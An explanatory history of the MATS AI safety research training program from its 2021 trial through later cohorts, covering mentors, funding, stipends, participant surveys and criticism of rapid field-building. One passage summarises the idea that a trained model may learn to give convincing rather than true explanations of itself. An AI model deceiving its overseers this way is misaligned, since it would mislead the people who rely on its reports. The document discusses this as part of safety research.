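# The cohorts of the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars program (MATS), 2021 to 2026

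## What MATS is and how it began in 2021

MATS is a research training program in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It pairs people entering the field with established researchers, who supervise them on a project for two or three months, mostly in Berkeley, California. The program started in late 2021 as a part-time online trial with a single supervisor. By the autumn of 2026 it had reached its eleventh cohort and had offices in Berkeley and London. MATS says its main goal is to grow the research fields of AI safety and security.

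MATS calls its participants scholars or, more often now, fellows. They come from machine learning, mathematics and computer science, as well as physics, policy, economics and biology, and don't need previous experience in AI safety. The mentors are academics, researchers at AI companies and independent researchers. A stream is the research agenda of one mentor or a small team of mentors, together with the scholars who work on it. People apply to particular streams, and the mentors of each stream choose whom to accept, so applicants have to fit a mentor's agenda as well as show general promise.

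Mentors often have only an hour or two a week to discuss the technical side of a scholar's work, according to *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, the program's review of its fourth cohort. MATS provides most of the other support, including money, housing, an office, seminars, and staff who coach scholars on planning and productivity. Senior researchers can therefore take on juniors, who help with the research, without much time or effort.

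In the early cohorts the program had three phases. The first was a remote training phase that lasted a few weeks. Scholars took a general course on alignment (the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend) and read what their mentors assigned. Some mentors dropped scholars at the end of this phase. The second was the research phase, the main program, when scholars worked full time on a project for eight weeks or more. In 2023, each scholar had to submit a plan halfway through this phase and give a talk at the end. The plan had to name the danger that motivated the research and explain how the project would reduce it.

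Graders' marks on those plans helped decide who could enter the extension phase, which offered further months of supported research in London or Berkeley. The extension is nearly as old as the program. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* records a grant for a London extension of the third cohort. The program's own summary no longer includes the training phase. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists 12 weeks of research followed by an optional extension of 6 to 12 months.

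### The trial of late 2021

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a Stanford University group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, ran the trial for about six weeks, ending in early December 2021. Its organizers wanted more people to work on what they called alignment theory. They said they had no exact definition of the term, but they meant reasoning about alignment from first principles rather than running experiments. One of their examples was *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on whether a trained AI system might come to pursue goals that differ from the ones its training rewarded.

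Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote that paper, was the only mentor. The organizers asked the discussion leaders of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course run from Cambridge, to recommend promising people, and then interviewed them. Participants were paid for ten hours a week. They worked through Hubinger's reading list, and each picked one piece of alignment writing from a selection he had made, usually a post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish such work. They were to distill the piece and then expand on it. The organizers planned to publish ten to fifteen of the results between December 7 and 17, a couple each day. They invited readers to vote and comment, but Hubinger's assessment of each post was to decide who continued.

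*Introduction to inaccessible information* is one of these posts. It restates the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's idea that a large model may contain knowledge that people cannot reliably extract. Training the model to explain itself may not help. If graders cannot tell true explanations from merely convincing ones, the training rewards both alike, and the model may learn to give whichever explanation is most convincing. The post adds to Christiano's text by checking several proposals for building safe AI against this problem, and argues that most of them would need at least a partial solution to it. It also discusses a project, newly announced at the time, to train a model on human-written explanations of its choices in a fantasy game, and expresses doubt that the model's own explanations would end up true. The post reports no experiments, and its author wrote in the comments of being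 "very new to this field".

It is unclear how many people took part. Ryan Kidd, a participant who now heads MATS, told the podcast host Jacob Haimes that the pilot "ended up being five different individuals". He described a six-week online reading group followed by two-month research projects, all of it "pretty informal". A total of five is hard to reconcile with ten to fifteen posts at one post per participant. Most likely, the trial had ten or more participants, and five of them went on to the research projects.

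Those projects took up the first months of 2022. Each scholar was to work on a problem from a list of Hubinger's, alone or in a team, and support would continue past two months if Hubinger judged the research good. SERI also provided an office and housing, which the online trial had not needed.

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded the trial, recommending three grants totaling $195,000 for a two-month program in which students would research alignment problems under a mentor's supervision. The money went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that handles administration for research groups, because it was managing the program's finances. A later grant record, Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, dates the earlier support to November 2021, so Open Philanthropy committed the money before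 the trial had produced any posts.

Viktor Warlop and Oliver Zhang ran the first program. During its research months, Kidd, who had led a student group and a PhD project in physics in Australia, traveled to Berkeley and gave them a list of recommendations. They invited him to help run the next round. Zhang then left to found the Center for AI Safety with the researcher Dan Hendrycks, and Warlop stayed for one more program. Christian Smith joined soon after Kidd, and the two have led MATS since.

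### The reasoning published in April 2022

*SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022), SERI's call for applications to a second and much larger program, contains the fullest early statement of MATS's purpose. In one section, the organizers explain why they designed the program as they did.

The organizers argued that alignment research had no settled paradigm, and that nobody could tell which of the many agendas that looked promising would work out. A program that put all its scholars on one agenda would lose everything if that agenda failed, so they meant to "decorrelate failure" by supporting many. The trial, by contrast, had had one mentor and one reading list.

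They also thought that working one-to-one with a mentor was the quickest way to learn to do alignment theory, and that a reading curriculum alone was worse for many people. For the first few months, they preferred scholars to work on their mentor's agenda instead of their own, partly because scholars could then be useful as research assistants. In the long run, they wanted scholars to pursue original agendas and mentor others.

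This makes mentor time the scarce resource, so the organizers said, "We'd rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant." Presumably they reasoned that a weak scholar takes up hours of a mentor's time every week of the program, while wrongly rejecting a strong applicant does little harm if the pool holds others as good who can take the place. Each mentor therefore wrote a set of selection questions, and applicants had to answer a separate set for every mentor they wanted. Mentors could shape the program to their preferences and leave at any time.

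This is in some tension with the organizers' belief, stated in the same text, that many people could become alignment researchers but lacked contacts, peers to talk to, enough money, or enough appetite for risk. A strict filter turns some of these people away, so the two positions are consistent only if mentors' time runs out before anything else does. By 2023, mentors' time was no longer the only limit. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* quotes the 2022 passage again with approval, but its account of how MATS chose mentors gives lack of funding as the reason for a cap on scholar numbers. It also argues that most of the program's expected impact comes from a small number of exceptional people, which would justify careful selection even if mentors had time to spare.

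The 2022 text leaves open how to choose among the many agendas. Kidd, who picked the mentors for the second program, told Haimes that from the beginning he had tried to work out how Open Philanthropy made its funding decisions and to copy the method. He did this by assembling a committee of the same kind of experts the funder would consult. Haimes objected that this sounded like choosing mentors to suit the funder. Kidd rejected that description but granted that in the early days the grant managers had discussed with MATS which kinds of research they wanted to support. He said MATS had made these decisions without consulting them for at least the last two and a half years. The early spread of agendas therefore seems to have reflected what one funder and its advisers found plausible, as well as the organizers' own views.

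### Numbering, names and legal form

MATS numbers its winter 2021–22 program 1.0, although it calls Summer 2022, numbered 2.0, its first full-scale program. Summer programs have even numbers and winter programs have odd ones, up to 10.0 in Summer 2026. MATS (2026), in an analysis of how it selects scholars, numbers the autumn 2026 program 11.0, which breaks the pattern. A ".1" marks a cohort's extension phase, so a scholar who started in Summer 2025 and stayed on was in 8.0 and then 8.1.

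The program was first called SERI MATS, for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars", with ML standing for machine learning. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0* (2023) records a June 2023 grant in which SERI was still the partner. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* (2023) lists AI Safety Support, another nonprofit, as the partner and gives the name as "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars". The added ampersand has some meaning, because the description of the program had also broadened. The June record described a program in AI alignment, and the November record added interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and governance, neither of which was alignment theory as the organizers understood it in 2021.

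*Apply to MATS 8.0* (2025), the call for the Summer 2025 program, still used that version of the name. By May 2026, MATS stood for "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security". The Alignment Forum gives the new expansion on a page still titled *SERI MATS*.

For its first two years, MATS was legally part of other organizations. BERI, an existing charity, was its fiscal sponsor until 2024, receiving and managing money on the program's behalf. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists a US tax filing for 2023 and a first donation of $1,000 from BERI on January 29, 2024, followed by $499,000 more four days later. Elsewhere MATS ties its incorporation as a charity to the Summer 2024 cohort, but the filing and donations are better evidence. They indicate that the new corporation existed in 2023 and became financially independent at the start of 2024. MATS Research is now an independent public charity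 under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code and the sole member of a separate British company.

### Where the information comes from

The sources on the cohorts vary by period. For 2021 to early 2023, they are announcements, which describe plans made before a program ran, and grant records, which give sums and purposes. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* and *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* report surveys of participants in those two programs, and *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* adds answers from 72 alumni of the first four programs, 46% of the total. From mid-2024, the main sources are cohort pages on the MATS website and admissions data, chiefly from the 2026 selection analysis, which is unsigned and hosted outside that website. Apart from the grant records, almost all of this material comes from MATS itself, which needs donors and applicants and so has reason to present its work well. The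 surveys are also voluntary, which can skew their results. MATS (2026) describes a 2025 survey with 123 respondents as heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni.

On each of MATS's cohort pages, only the opening paragraph describes the past cohort, and the rest describes the current program. *Summer 2022* opens with the 31 scholars and 7 mentors of that summer, then gives an application deadline of June 7 and a main program running from September 28 to December 4, 2026. The research management team and monthly computing budget it describes also belong to the 2026 program. The dates beside the listed publications are also unreliable. The page dates "SolidGoldMagikarp", a post about words that made GPT models misbehave, to April 2026, but it came out in early 2023.

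## Summer 2022 and Winter 2022–23: announcements and grant records

The first two full-scale programs were much larger than the trial. According to counts MATS published years later, Summer 2022 had 31 scholars and 7 mentors, and Winter 2022–23 had 58 scholars and 17 mentors. Both programs began with several weeks online, followed by eight weeks in Berkeley.

### Summer 2022

The call for applications named six mentors: Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. The seventh mentor was Mark Xu, according to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report by the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that helped pay for the program.

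The organizers planned three stages. From June 6 to July 1, scholars would spend about ten hours a week reading about one research agenda and discussing it in groups. From July 4 to 15, each scholar would work with a mentor on a "research sprint". Scholars whose sprints went well would then spend eight weeks in Berkeley, from July 25 to September 16.

The sprint tested how well each mentor and scholar worked together. Mentors had already chosen scholars by their written answers, but these reveal little about how a person does research from day to day. With the sprint, a bad match would take up two weeks of the mentor's time instead of ten, and MATS would find out before paying for housing in Berkeley. The scholar would still receive $6,000 for completing the reading and the sprint. But the sprint ended only nine days before the first day in Berkeley, so scholars had to keep the rest of the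 summer free without knowing whether they would be going.

It is unclear how many people MATS turned away through the sprint. MATS has published only one figure for the cohort, 31. If that counts only the scholars who reached Berkeley, more may have started online.

MATS now says the online part lasted five weeks, but the organizers had planned six for the reading and the sprint together. Four posts that link to *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* appeared within about seven hours on July 18, and the title of one describes it as a distillation "for SERI MATS". They seem to have shared a deadline just after the sprint, so the online part probably ended on time. It may have started a week late, since the organizers had moved the application deadline from May 15 to May 22 and at least one applicant was still waiting for an answer after May 27, the promised date. Alternatively, MATS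 may have misremembered the length.

In Berkeley, scholars ate lunch and dinner at the offices of Lightcone Infrastructure, which ran a shared workspace for alignment researchers. One scholar in Wentworth's stream later guessed that at least 15% of the program's value came from these meals.

### Winter 2022–23

Kidd, Warlop and Smith announced the next program in *SERI MATS Program* (2022) and named 17 mentors. Barnes, Hubinger, Wentworth and Armstrong had supervised scholars in the summer. The other thirteen were Alex Turner, Andrew Critch, Dan Hendrycks, Jesse Clifton, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Owain Evans, Quintin Pope, Rebecca Gorman, Richard Ngo, Vanessa Kosoy, Victoria Krakovna and Vivek Hebbar. Hebbar was a MATS alumnus, so within a year one of the program's own scholars had become a mentor, as its organizers had hoped.

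MATS's later page also gives 17 mentors, but probably not all of them supervised research in Berkeley. In 2024 Kidd wrote that MATS had supported Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo in winter 2022–23 as part of its interest in AI governance, and that both had declined to take scholars past the training phase. The announcement's list of 17 included Ngo but not Kokotajlo, who presumably joined later. If nothing else changed, 18 mentors took part in the training phase and 16 in the research phase. MATS may have copied the later page's figure from the announcement, or another mentor may have joined for the research phase. The safest reading is that MATS announced 17 mentors and about 16 supervised research. Bergal and colleagues mention 15, but they were writing in mid-2023 and may have meant that summer's program.

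The figure of 58 scholars is similarly uncertain. It may include some who left after training, because people in Ngo's and Kokotajlo's streams could have continued only with another mentor or on their own.

The organizers planned six weeks of online training from November 7, at 10 to 20 hours a week, and then full-time work in Berkeley from January 3 to February 24. As in the summer, only some scholars would go on to Berkeley. The timetable no longer included a sprint, but the term "research sprint" still appears in one answer in the announcement, perhaps left over from the summer's text. Applicants could also propose their own research, independent of any mentor, although the organizers expected to accept fewer people that way.

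According to a participant's account, *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, scholars in one stream instead met online four days a week, usually for about an hour. The fourth session of the third week fell on Thanksgiving, November 24, so training started in the week of November 7, as planned.

Each week had a theme, such as experiments, writing or theory. In the first week, Wentworth set up a toy-car track on a table, and small groups had to work out where a ball rolling off it would land, ideally before the first attempt. In the second week, scholars trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and tried to calculate how its error changes around the trained solution. In the fourth week, they tried to define the "boundary" of an agent mathematically, then to state and prove a claim using such definitions. In the last week, they presented plans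 for their own work, and Wentworth commented on them.

The participant got little done in the experiments and came away preferring theory and writing. Wentworth replied that many of the exercises had needed more time than he gave them. He also thought he had run the session on conjectures badly, because many scholars made an intuitive idea precise but then made no claim about it. Training in this stream taught research skills and gave people some idea of what suited them, but it did not include anything comparable to two weeks of supervised research. A poor match was more likely to become clear in Berkeley. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, a post from May 2023, reported that several scholars had switched mentors during the program because their interests had diverged.

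The winter program also introduced Scholar Support, a staff team that coached scholars individually. Scholars ran their own study groups, including one on linear algebra, and gave short talks every week.

### Stipends and grants

Both programs paid stipends of $6,000 for the online part and $16,000 for the Berkeley part. Berkeley lasted eight weeks, so at 40 hours a week its stipend came to $50 an hour. The online stipend may have been based on the same rate, since the summer's 40 hours of reading and two full-time weeks of sprint would total 120 hours. The winter's training took between 60 and 120 hours for the same $6,000.

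MATS later said that its grants were well below what the median scholar could earn in an industry internship, but well above comparable academic pay. It described paying less than industry as deliberate, because lower pay made the program less attractive to people who mainly wanted a career in AI.

The main grants on public record for the two cohorts and their London extensions come to about $3.6 million.

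| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1,008,127 | Second cohort (three grants) |
| June 2022 | Long-Term Future Fund | Warlop | $316,000 | The program |
| June 2022 | Long-Term Future Fund | Warlop | $27,000 | Managing the first two programs |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | Third cohort (three grants) |
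| October 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Conjecture | $457,380 | London extension |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Conjecture | $245,000 | London extension, third cohort |

Open Philanthropy's main support rose by about half between the two cohorts while the number of scholars nearly doubled, so support per scholar fell from about $32,500 to $26,500. The program did not necessarily become cheaper to run, because it is uncertain how much other funders contributed.

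The organizers wrote in October 2022 that SERI could not provide any funding and that the Long-Term Future Fund had offered to pay the winter stipends. Full stipends for 58 scholars would come to about $1.28 million, far more than the fund's published grants would cover. The fund lists no grant to the program as a whole between July 2022 and March 2023. It left some grants out of its report at the recipients' request, but these totaled $1.41 million across 52 recipients, so a grant large enough to cover the stipends is unlikely to be among them. In the summer, stipends for 31 scholars would have come to $682,000, more than twice the fund's $316,000. Open Philanthropy most likely funded a large part of the stipends in both programs.

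### The London extension

Conjecture was a for-profit alignment company in London, founded in late 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022) records that the $457,380 covered office space and operations support for an extension of a cohort that had started in Berkeley. It does not name the cohort, but the winter scholars had not yet been chosen in October 2022, so the grant was probably for an extension of the Summer 2022 program. The second grant, of April 2023, explicitly concerned the third cohort.

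In October 2022, the organizers planned two-month extensions in Berkeley or London. By May 2023, MATS was describing a four-month program, saying that two months in Berkeley were sometimes too short to tell who was promising. Two grants from the Long-Term Future Fund were for periods at or near four months. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi received $32,000 for a four-month extension in London, and Matt MacDermott received $24,000 for three months at an unstated location. Both grants come to $8,000 a month, close to the rate in Berkeley.

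Visas may have been one reason for choosing London. The organizers told applicants from countries in the US visa waiver program that they could stay in the US for up to 90 days. The winter's research phase took 53 of those days, so even a two-month extension in Berkeley would have required a visa.

The number of scholars who went to London under Conjecture is unknown. Feuillade-Montixi is the only one named in the fund's list as having gone. The first grant was large enough to suggest a sizable group, but it paid for an office and staff, so the number of scholars cannot be worked out from it.

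Some people in the field objected to Conjecture's role. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an anonymous post of June 2023, described the company as MATS's fiscal sponsor in London, a closer relationship than providing an office. The critics thought Conjecture's research was weak and its chief executive untrustworthy, and they worried that newcomers who met the company through programs like MATS would think too highly of it. Conjecture called the post a "hit piece". Caleb Parikh, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, shared some of the concerns about the chief executive but trusted Conjecture to run events competently, partly because of its help to MATS. The two views are compatible, since the critics were concerned more with the company's reputation and influence than with how well it ran an office.

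### What funders saw afterwards

MATS does not seem to have published a full survey report on either cohort, and it wrote its cohort pages late enough that it could choose to feature scholars who had done well. The Long-Term Future Fund's report is useful because the fund's managers had to judge the program and some of its scholars as outsiders.

Parikh thought that MATS had substantially increased the number of mentored positions in alignment research. He wrote that it had many more qualified applicants than places and that the "vast majority" of scholars reported a good experience, but gave no figures for either. He thought one drawback compared with an internship was that scholars had no employer who might keep them on, so fewer had a natural route into a job with a manager. Many had instead started independent projects with grants from the fund, or continued under the same mentor.

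The fund's list includes four grants from September and October 2022, just after the summer program, to people continuing their research after MATS. They ranged from $40,000 for six months to $100,000 for a year. Funding then became scarcer. The winter announcement had suggested that alumni could also apply to the FTX Future Fund, but the cryptocurrency exchange behind that fund collapsed in November 2022, during the training phase. At the end of the year, the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for grants, and it estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of its earlier grants from 2022.

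In March 2023 four scholars received $167,480 to continue a MATS project on detecting dishonesty in AI systems. They were extending a method for finding a signal inside a language model that indicates whether a statement is true. Thomas Larsen, who assessed the application, doubted that this line of work would do much to solve alignment, and noted that none of the four had an established research record, though they had published several papers. He supported the grant because they had produced reasonable output at MATS and had strong references from Wentworth and from Collin Burns, the original method's lead author.

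Jessica Rumbelow received $195,000 the same month to found Leap Laboratories, an interpretability research organization. Matthew Gray, who assessed the grant, was excited about it mainly because of Rumbelow's work at MATS with Matthew Watkins on anomalous tokens, the "SolidGoldMagikarp" research. In both cases, work done during the program helped scholars win funding. But the fund's report describes successful applications and doesn't show how many scholars applied and failed, or left the field.

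MATS cites founders among its winter scholars, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus. It is hard to know how much the program contributed to their success. Hobbhahn, for example, had already received two grants totaling $80,103 from the Long-Term Future Fund in the first half of 2022, one for research and one to pilot a scheme for getting promising people into AI safety faster.

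## Summer 2023 and Winter 2023–24: participant surveys

MATS surveyed the scholars and mentors in its fourth and fifth programs and published a long review of each program. The cohorts were almost the same size, but from one to the next MATS changed how it prepared and coached scholars, what they earned and where they worked. It justified most of these changes with survey answers or attendance figures.

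In Summer 2023, 461 people applied to MATS, according to *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* by Rocket, Gil and colleagues (first published as *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*). MATS admitted 69 applicants to four weeks of remote training in June, and 60 scholars took part in the research phase, from July 10 to September 1. Fifty worked in person, most of them in an office next to Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. The other ten worked remotely.

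In Winter 2023–24, 429 people applied and 63 took part, five of them entirely remotely. The research phase ran from January 8 to March 15 at Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley. Both reviews report an acceptance rate of about 15%, but the summer figure is for the training phase. The rate for the research phase was 13% in the summer and 15% in the winter.

The summer figures don't quite fit together. The drop from 69 to 60 is a loss of nine people, but MATS (2023), the call for applications to the winter program, reports that 22 people completed the last training phase under Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, and that nine continued. If "last" means the summer, Nanda's stream alone lost 13. The 69 may leave out some of his trainees, or some scholars may have joined after training.

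Rocket and colleagues list 15 mentors for the summer, one of whom took nobody because he or she found no applicant good enough. They count Lee Sharkey among the mentors returning from Winter 2022–23, although the announcement of that program did not name him. If Sharkey joined late, the earlier cohort's research phase did have 17 mentors, even without Ngo and Kokotajlo.

In the winter, 23 people mentored, of whom 7 were returning and 16 were new. The body of *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* names all 23, but its summary gives the total as 20, probably because MATS counted four of the new mentors as one. The four belonged to a single group at New York University that had advertised for scholars jointly. MATS's cohort page, *Winter 2024*, mixes the two counts, listing 20 mentors in total and 16 new ones.

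### From a reading course to strategy discussions

During the summer's training phase, scholars were supposed to take Alignment 201, a reading course with four group discussions. About a quarter attended no discussions, and only about 15% attended all four. Scholars rated the course 6.8 out of 10 on average, and its net promoter score was −18, on a scale from −100 to +100. This score is the percentage of respondents who rated their likelihood of recommending the course at 9 or 10 on a scale of 1 to 10, minus the percentage who rated it at 6 or below.

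Attendance was poor partly because many mentors had set their own reading and some had told scholars to give the course low priority. MATS also pointed out that the course was designed for people studying remotely and part time, with little help from a teacher. MATS scholars would soon be living in the same place and working full time.

MATS dropped the two weeks of training it had planned for January and started the research phase two weeks early. In each of the first seven weeks, scholars who had not opted out met to discuss one question about strategy, such as how hard alignment is or which government measures would reduce the risk from AI.

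This wasn't a clear improvement. The median scholar went to four of the seven discussions, and more than half of scholars wanted fewer. One scholar said that the discussions took about half a day with the reading, which became harder to spare as deadlines approached, and would have preferred more of them early on. That is an argument for something like the old training phase. MATS decided to keep the discussions but make them opt-in.

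Nanda kept a training phase because he used it to choose his scholars. He took 30 people for about a month before Christmas, taught them interpretability, and had them do a research sprint in pairs. Ten continued to Berkeley.

### From Scholar Support to Research Management

In the summer, scholars could book sessions with the five coaches of the Scholar Support team. The coaches did not tell mentors what scholars said in these sessions. Mentors' opinions affected who got into the extension, so scholars had a reason to hide their problems from their mentors.

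Of the 60 scholars, 49 used the service, though ten of them accounted for half the hours. MATS asked users what size of grant they would have accepted in place of the coaching. The average answer was $3,705 and the median was $750. The median is a much better guide because one scholar answered $40,000 and confirmed that this was not a typo. About 30 people seem to have answered a similar question about productive hours gained, and if as many answered this one, that scholar accounts for about a third of the total.

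MATS came to think that strict confidentiality wasted useful information. In the autumn extension it tried an alternative with Ethan Perez, who had joined as a mentor that summer. A staff member held a compulsory weekly meeting with each of Perez's scholars, asked about progress, obstacles, computing needs and feedback for Perez, and sent him a report. Perez said the reports provided "almost all of the value" of his own individual check-ins. For the winter, MATS made this model, Research Management, its main form of coaching.

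Scholars rated the two services about equally. Their average likelihood of recommending the coaching was 7.9 out of 10 in both programs. The median scholar valued it at $1,000 in the winter and reported gaining ten productive hours over ten weeks, compared with eight hours over eight weeks in the summer. Any benefit from the change went to the mentors, whose median valuation was $3,000. One mentor switched from group to individual meetings after learning from a research manager that scholars wanted them.

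Scholars might say less to someone who reports to their mentor. Scholar Support was designed to avoid this problem, which neither survey could measure. MATS intended to pass on information only with the scholar's consent. It also kept a separate community manager, with whom scholars could discuss conflicts and mental health without it affecting their evaluation.

### The pay cut

Scholars earned $40 an hour in Summer 2023 and $30 in Winter 2023–24, down from the equivalent of $50 in Winter 2022–23. Total pay for the research phase fell only from $12,800 in the summer to $12,000 in the winter, because the winter phase was two weeks longer. However, SERI MATS (2023), the summer's call for applications, had also offered a training stipend, which only Nanda's trainees could get in Winter 2023–24.

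MATS had asked alumni for the lowest stipend at which they would have taken part. The average was $13.50 an hour, or $21.79 excluding the 35% who would have come for free. The new rate would have satisfied 85% of the alumni surveyed. As MATS acknowledged, these people already knew how useful the program had been to them, and anyone who had turned it down because of the pay would not be an alumnus. The survey therefore can't show how many good applicants a lower rate would put off, though MATS had heard of one such case.

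MATS says the cut let it accept about 18 more scholars. If stipends are the only cost, the arithmetic supports this:

- Ten weeks of 40 hours cost $12,000 per scholar at the new rate and $16,000 at the old one, a saving of $252,000 on 63 scholars.
- MATS reports that 24 of Nanda's trainees received $4,800 each. At the old rate they would have received $6,400, so this saved another $38,400.
- The total saving of $290,400 equals 18 stipends at the old rate. The same money would have paid for about 45 scholars instead of 63.

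However, an extra scholar also needs housing, a desk and staff time. If these added a hypothetical $16,000 per person, the saving would pay for nine extra scholars.

### Lighthaven

In winter 2023–24, MATS moved to Lighthaven and used the whole campus for housing and work. Some summer scholars had already lived in one of its buildings. The move does not seem to have come from a survey result. Constellation was running two programs of its own that winter, which may have left less room nearby.

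MATS worried that scholars who lived at their office would overwork, or that the office would feel too informal. Of the 56 scholars who answered, 44 thought their work-life balance was about right and eight said they had worked too much. Eight wanted a more professional office. Mentors were more critical. One had to meet scholars on a couch in a public area, and another found the campus "not great for work". Scholars did not rate the office as noticeably more important to the program than alumni had rated earlier offices.

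### The two extensions

After the summer, 33 scholars applied for a four-month extension and MATS accepted 25. Sixteen went to the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for AI safety researchers. Two stayed in Berkeley at the offices of the research organization FAR AI, and seven worked remotely.

After the winter program, 50 scholars applied for the extension and MATS accepted 36. In May 2024, MATS reported that 56% of them (about 20) were at LISA, 11% (about 4) were in Berkeley and the rest (about 12) were remote. Its later review of this extension gives 45% (about 16) at LISA, 11% (about 4) in Berkeley and 45% (about 16) remote. Perhaps four people who had planned to work at LISA worked elsewhere. The later review also counts 26 scholars in the previous extension instead of 25, so someone may have joined late. Visas were still a reason to choose London, where scholars from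 abroad could stay for up to six months to do independent research.

MATS chose scholars for the extension based on their mentors' endorsements, the grades on their research plans, and whether they had outside funding. Funding probably mattered most, since the number of winter scholars who had it (35) nearly matched the number MATS accepted (36). The Long-Term Future Fund approved 30 of the 42 winter scholars who applied to it, and five others already had grants.

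For its review of the second extension, which ran from April to July 2024, MATS surveyed 16 scholars near the end, most of them at LISA. About five months afterwards, it surveyed and interviewed 18. Around 75% had published their research as a paper, a blog post or code. According to the review's summary, 57% of those who published had work accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of everyone, but according to the body, 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. At most half the cohort answered either survey, so neither figure is precise.

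Of the 18 people who answered later, 61% were working full time on AI safety, many of them independently, and three were unemployed. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do this and succeeded. One person joined such a company, but in a role unrelated to safety. MATS called the unemployment a partial failure on its part and planned more career coaching.

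### What the ratings can show

Scholars and mentors in both cohorts were very positive.

| Average answer, out of 10 unless stated | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars' likelihood of recommending MATS | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| Net promoter score from the same question | +69 | +74 |
| Scholars' rating of their mentor | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Mentors' support for scholars' research continuing | 8.1 | 8.1 |
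| Scholars' gain in knowledge of research agendas | +1.75 | +1.93 |
| New professional contacts (median) | 4.5 | 5 |

The ratings are good evidence that scholars enjoyed the program and thought it worth their time. In the winter, 56 of the 63 scholars completed the final survey, though those who had a bad time may be overrepresented among the other seven. Some of the other summer questions had far fewer responses. Only 17 scholars compared MATS with what they would otherwise have done, and all of them thought the alternative would have been less useful.

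It is much harder to tell how much the program improved anyone's research, because scholars graded their own skills and there was no comparison group. Many would have learned a good deal anyway. Half the summer cohort said they might otherwise have done research independently, and 13% of the winter cohort would have had a mentor somewhere else. MATS could have tracked narrowly rejected applicants for comparison, but neither review does so.

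Mentors' ratings provide a view besides the scholars' own, but mentors had chosen the scholars they rated and had different standards. In the winter, mentors thought that 43 of 56 scholars could publish a first-author paper at a top conference within a year, and that 23 could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company. The later extension survey suggests that the second prediction was too optimistic, although the survey reached only some of these scholars and took place shortly before the year ended.

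MATS was also evaluating its own program, and in the summary of its summer review it emphasized that mentors had rated their enthusiasm for the research continuing at 7 out of 10 or higher for 94% of scholars. A reader objected that a 7 counts as neutral in a net promoter score. MATS then added that score, +38, and corrected a chart that had cut off the highest ratings. One mentor replied that they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, so the threshold of 7 may have been less misleading than it looked.

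### Was the program growing too fast?

In May 2023, while choosing the summer cohort, MATS answered critics of programs trying to expand the field quickly. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* lists the critics' worries: there were too few jobs, some newcomers would end up making AI more powerful instead of safer, and naive or deferential people would lower the quality of the field's thinking.

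MATS replied that its alumni were founding organizations that hired others. It said the median scholar was a graduate student in a technical subject who would probably have worked in AI anyway, and that hard application questions put off people who were not serious about safety. To discourage deference, it made scholars defend their own research plans and mixed the streams in housing and discussion groups. It also estimated that one additional typical scholar working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical researchers making AI more capable, but offered little support for that ratio beyond the remark that most capabilities work is pointless.

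In its summer review, MATS conceded that some scholars seemed unlikely ever to do research valuable enough to justify mentoring them, and that it could have identified them with better applications. For the winter, it bought enough programming tests from CodeSignal for 20–32% of the applicants to each mentor who used them. Of the accepted scholars, 40% had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. This shows that the cohort could program well, but mentors had the scores when they chose scholars, so some difference was to be expected.

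Replying for MATS in May 2024, Kidd reported that mentors had given the median winter scholar 8 out of 10 for motivation to reduce the risks of AI, and had given 85% of scholars at least 6. A score of 5 meant that the person might switch fields if safety work became too inconvenient. Kidd found this encouraging. Another commenter objected that many of the mentors worked at leading AI companies, and so were poorly placed to judge whether scholars wanted to work there for the wrong reasons. MATS answered that mentors at these companies had rated their scholars lower than other mentors did, at 7.3 on average compared with 8.0. It suggested that these mentors were stricter judges, that their scholars were less committed, or both. The commenter thought it much more likely that the scholars were less committed.

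Neither side mentioned that the summer average on what seems to be the same question was 8.9, about a point or more above both winter averages. Most of the winter mentors were new and may have graded more harshly, but the critics would have predicted this drop. But few alumni seem to have left for capabilities work. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, which covers the summer cohort but not the winter one, one respondent (1.4%) reported working on capabilities, while 78% were working on alignment.

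### Interpretability, company jobs and governance

Interpretability featured in 52% of the winter cohort's final talks and took up the whole first day of presentations. When MATS asked scholars which organizations they wanted at a career fair, the top three choices among the 23 who answered were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI.

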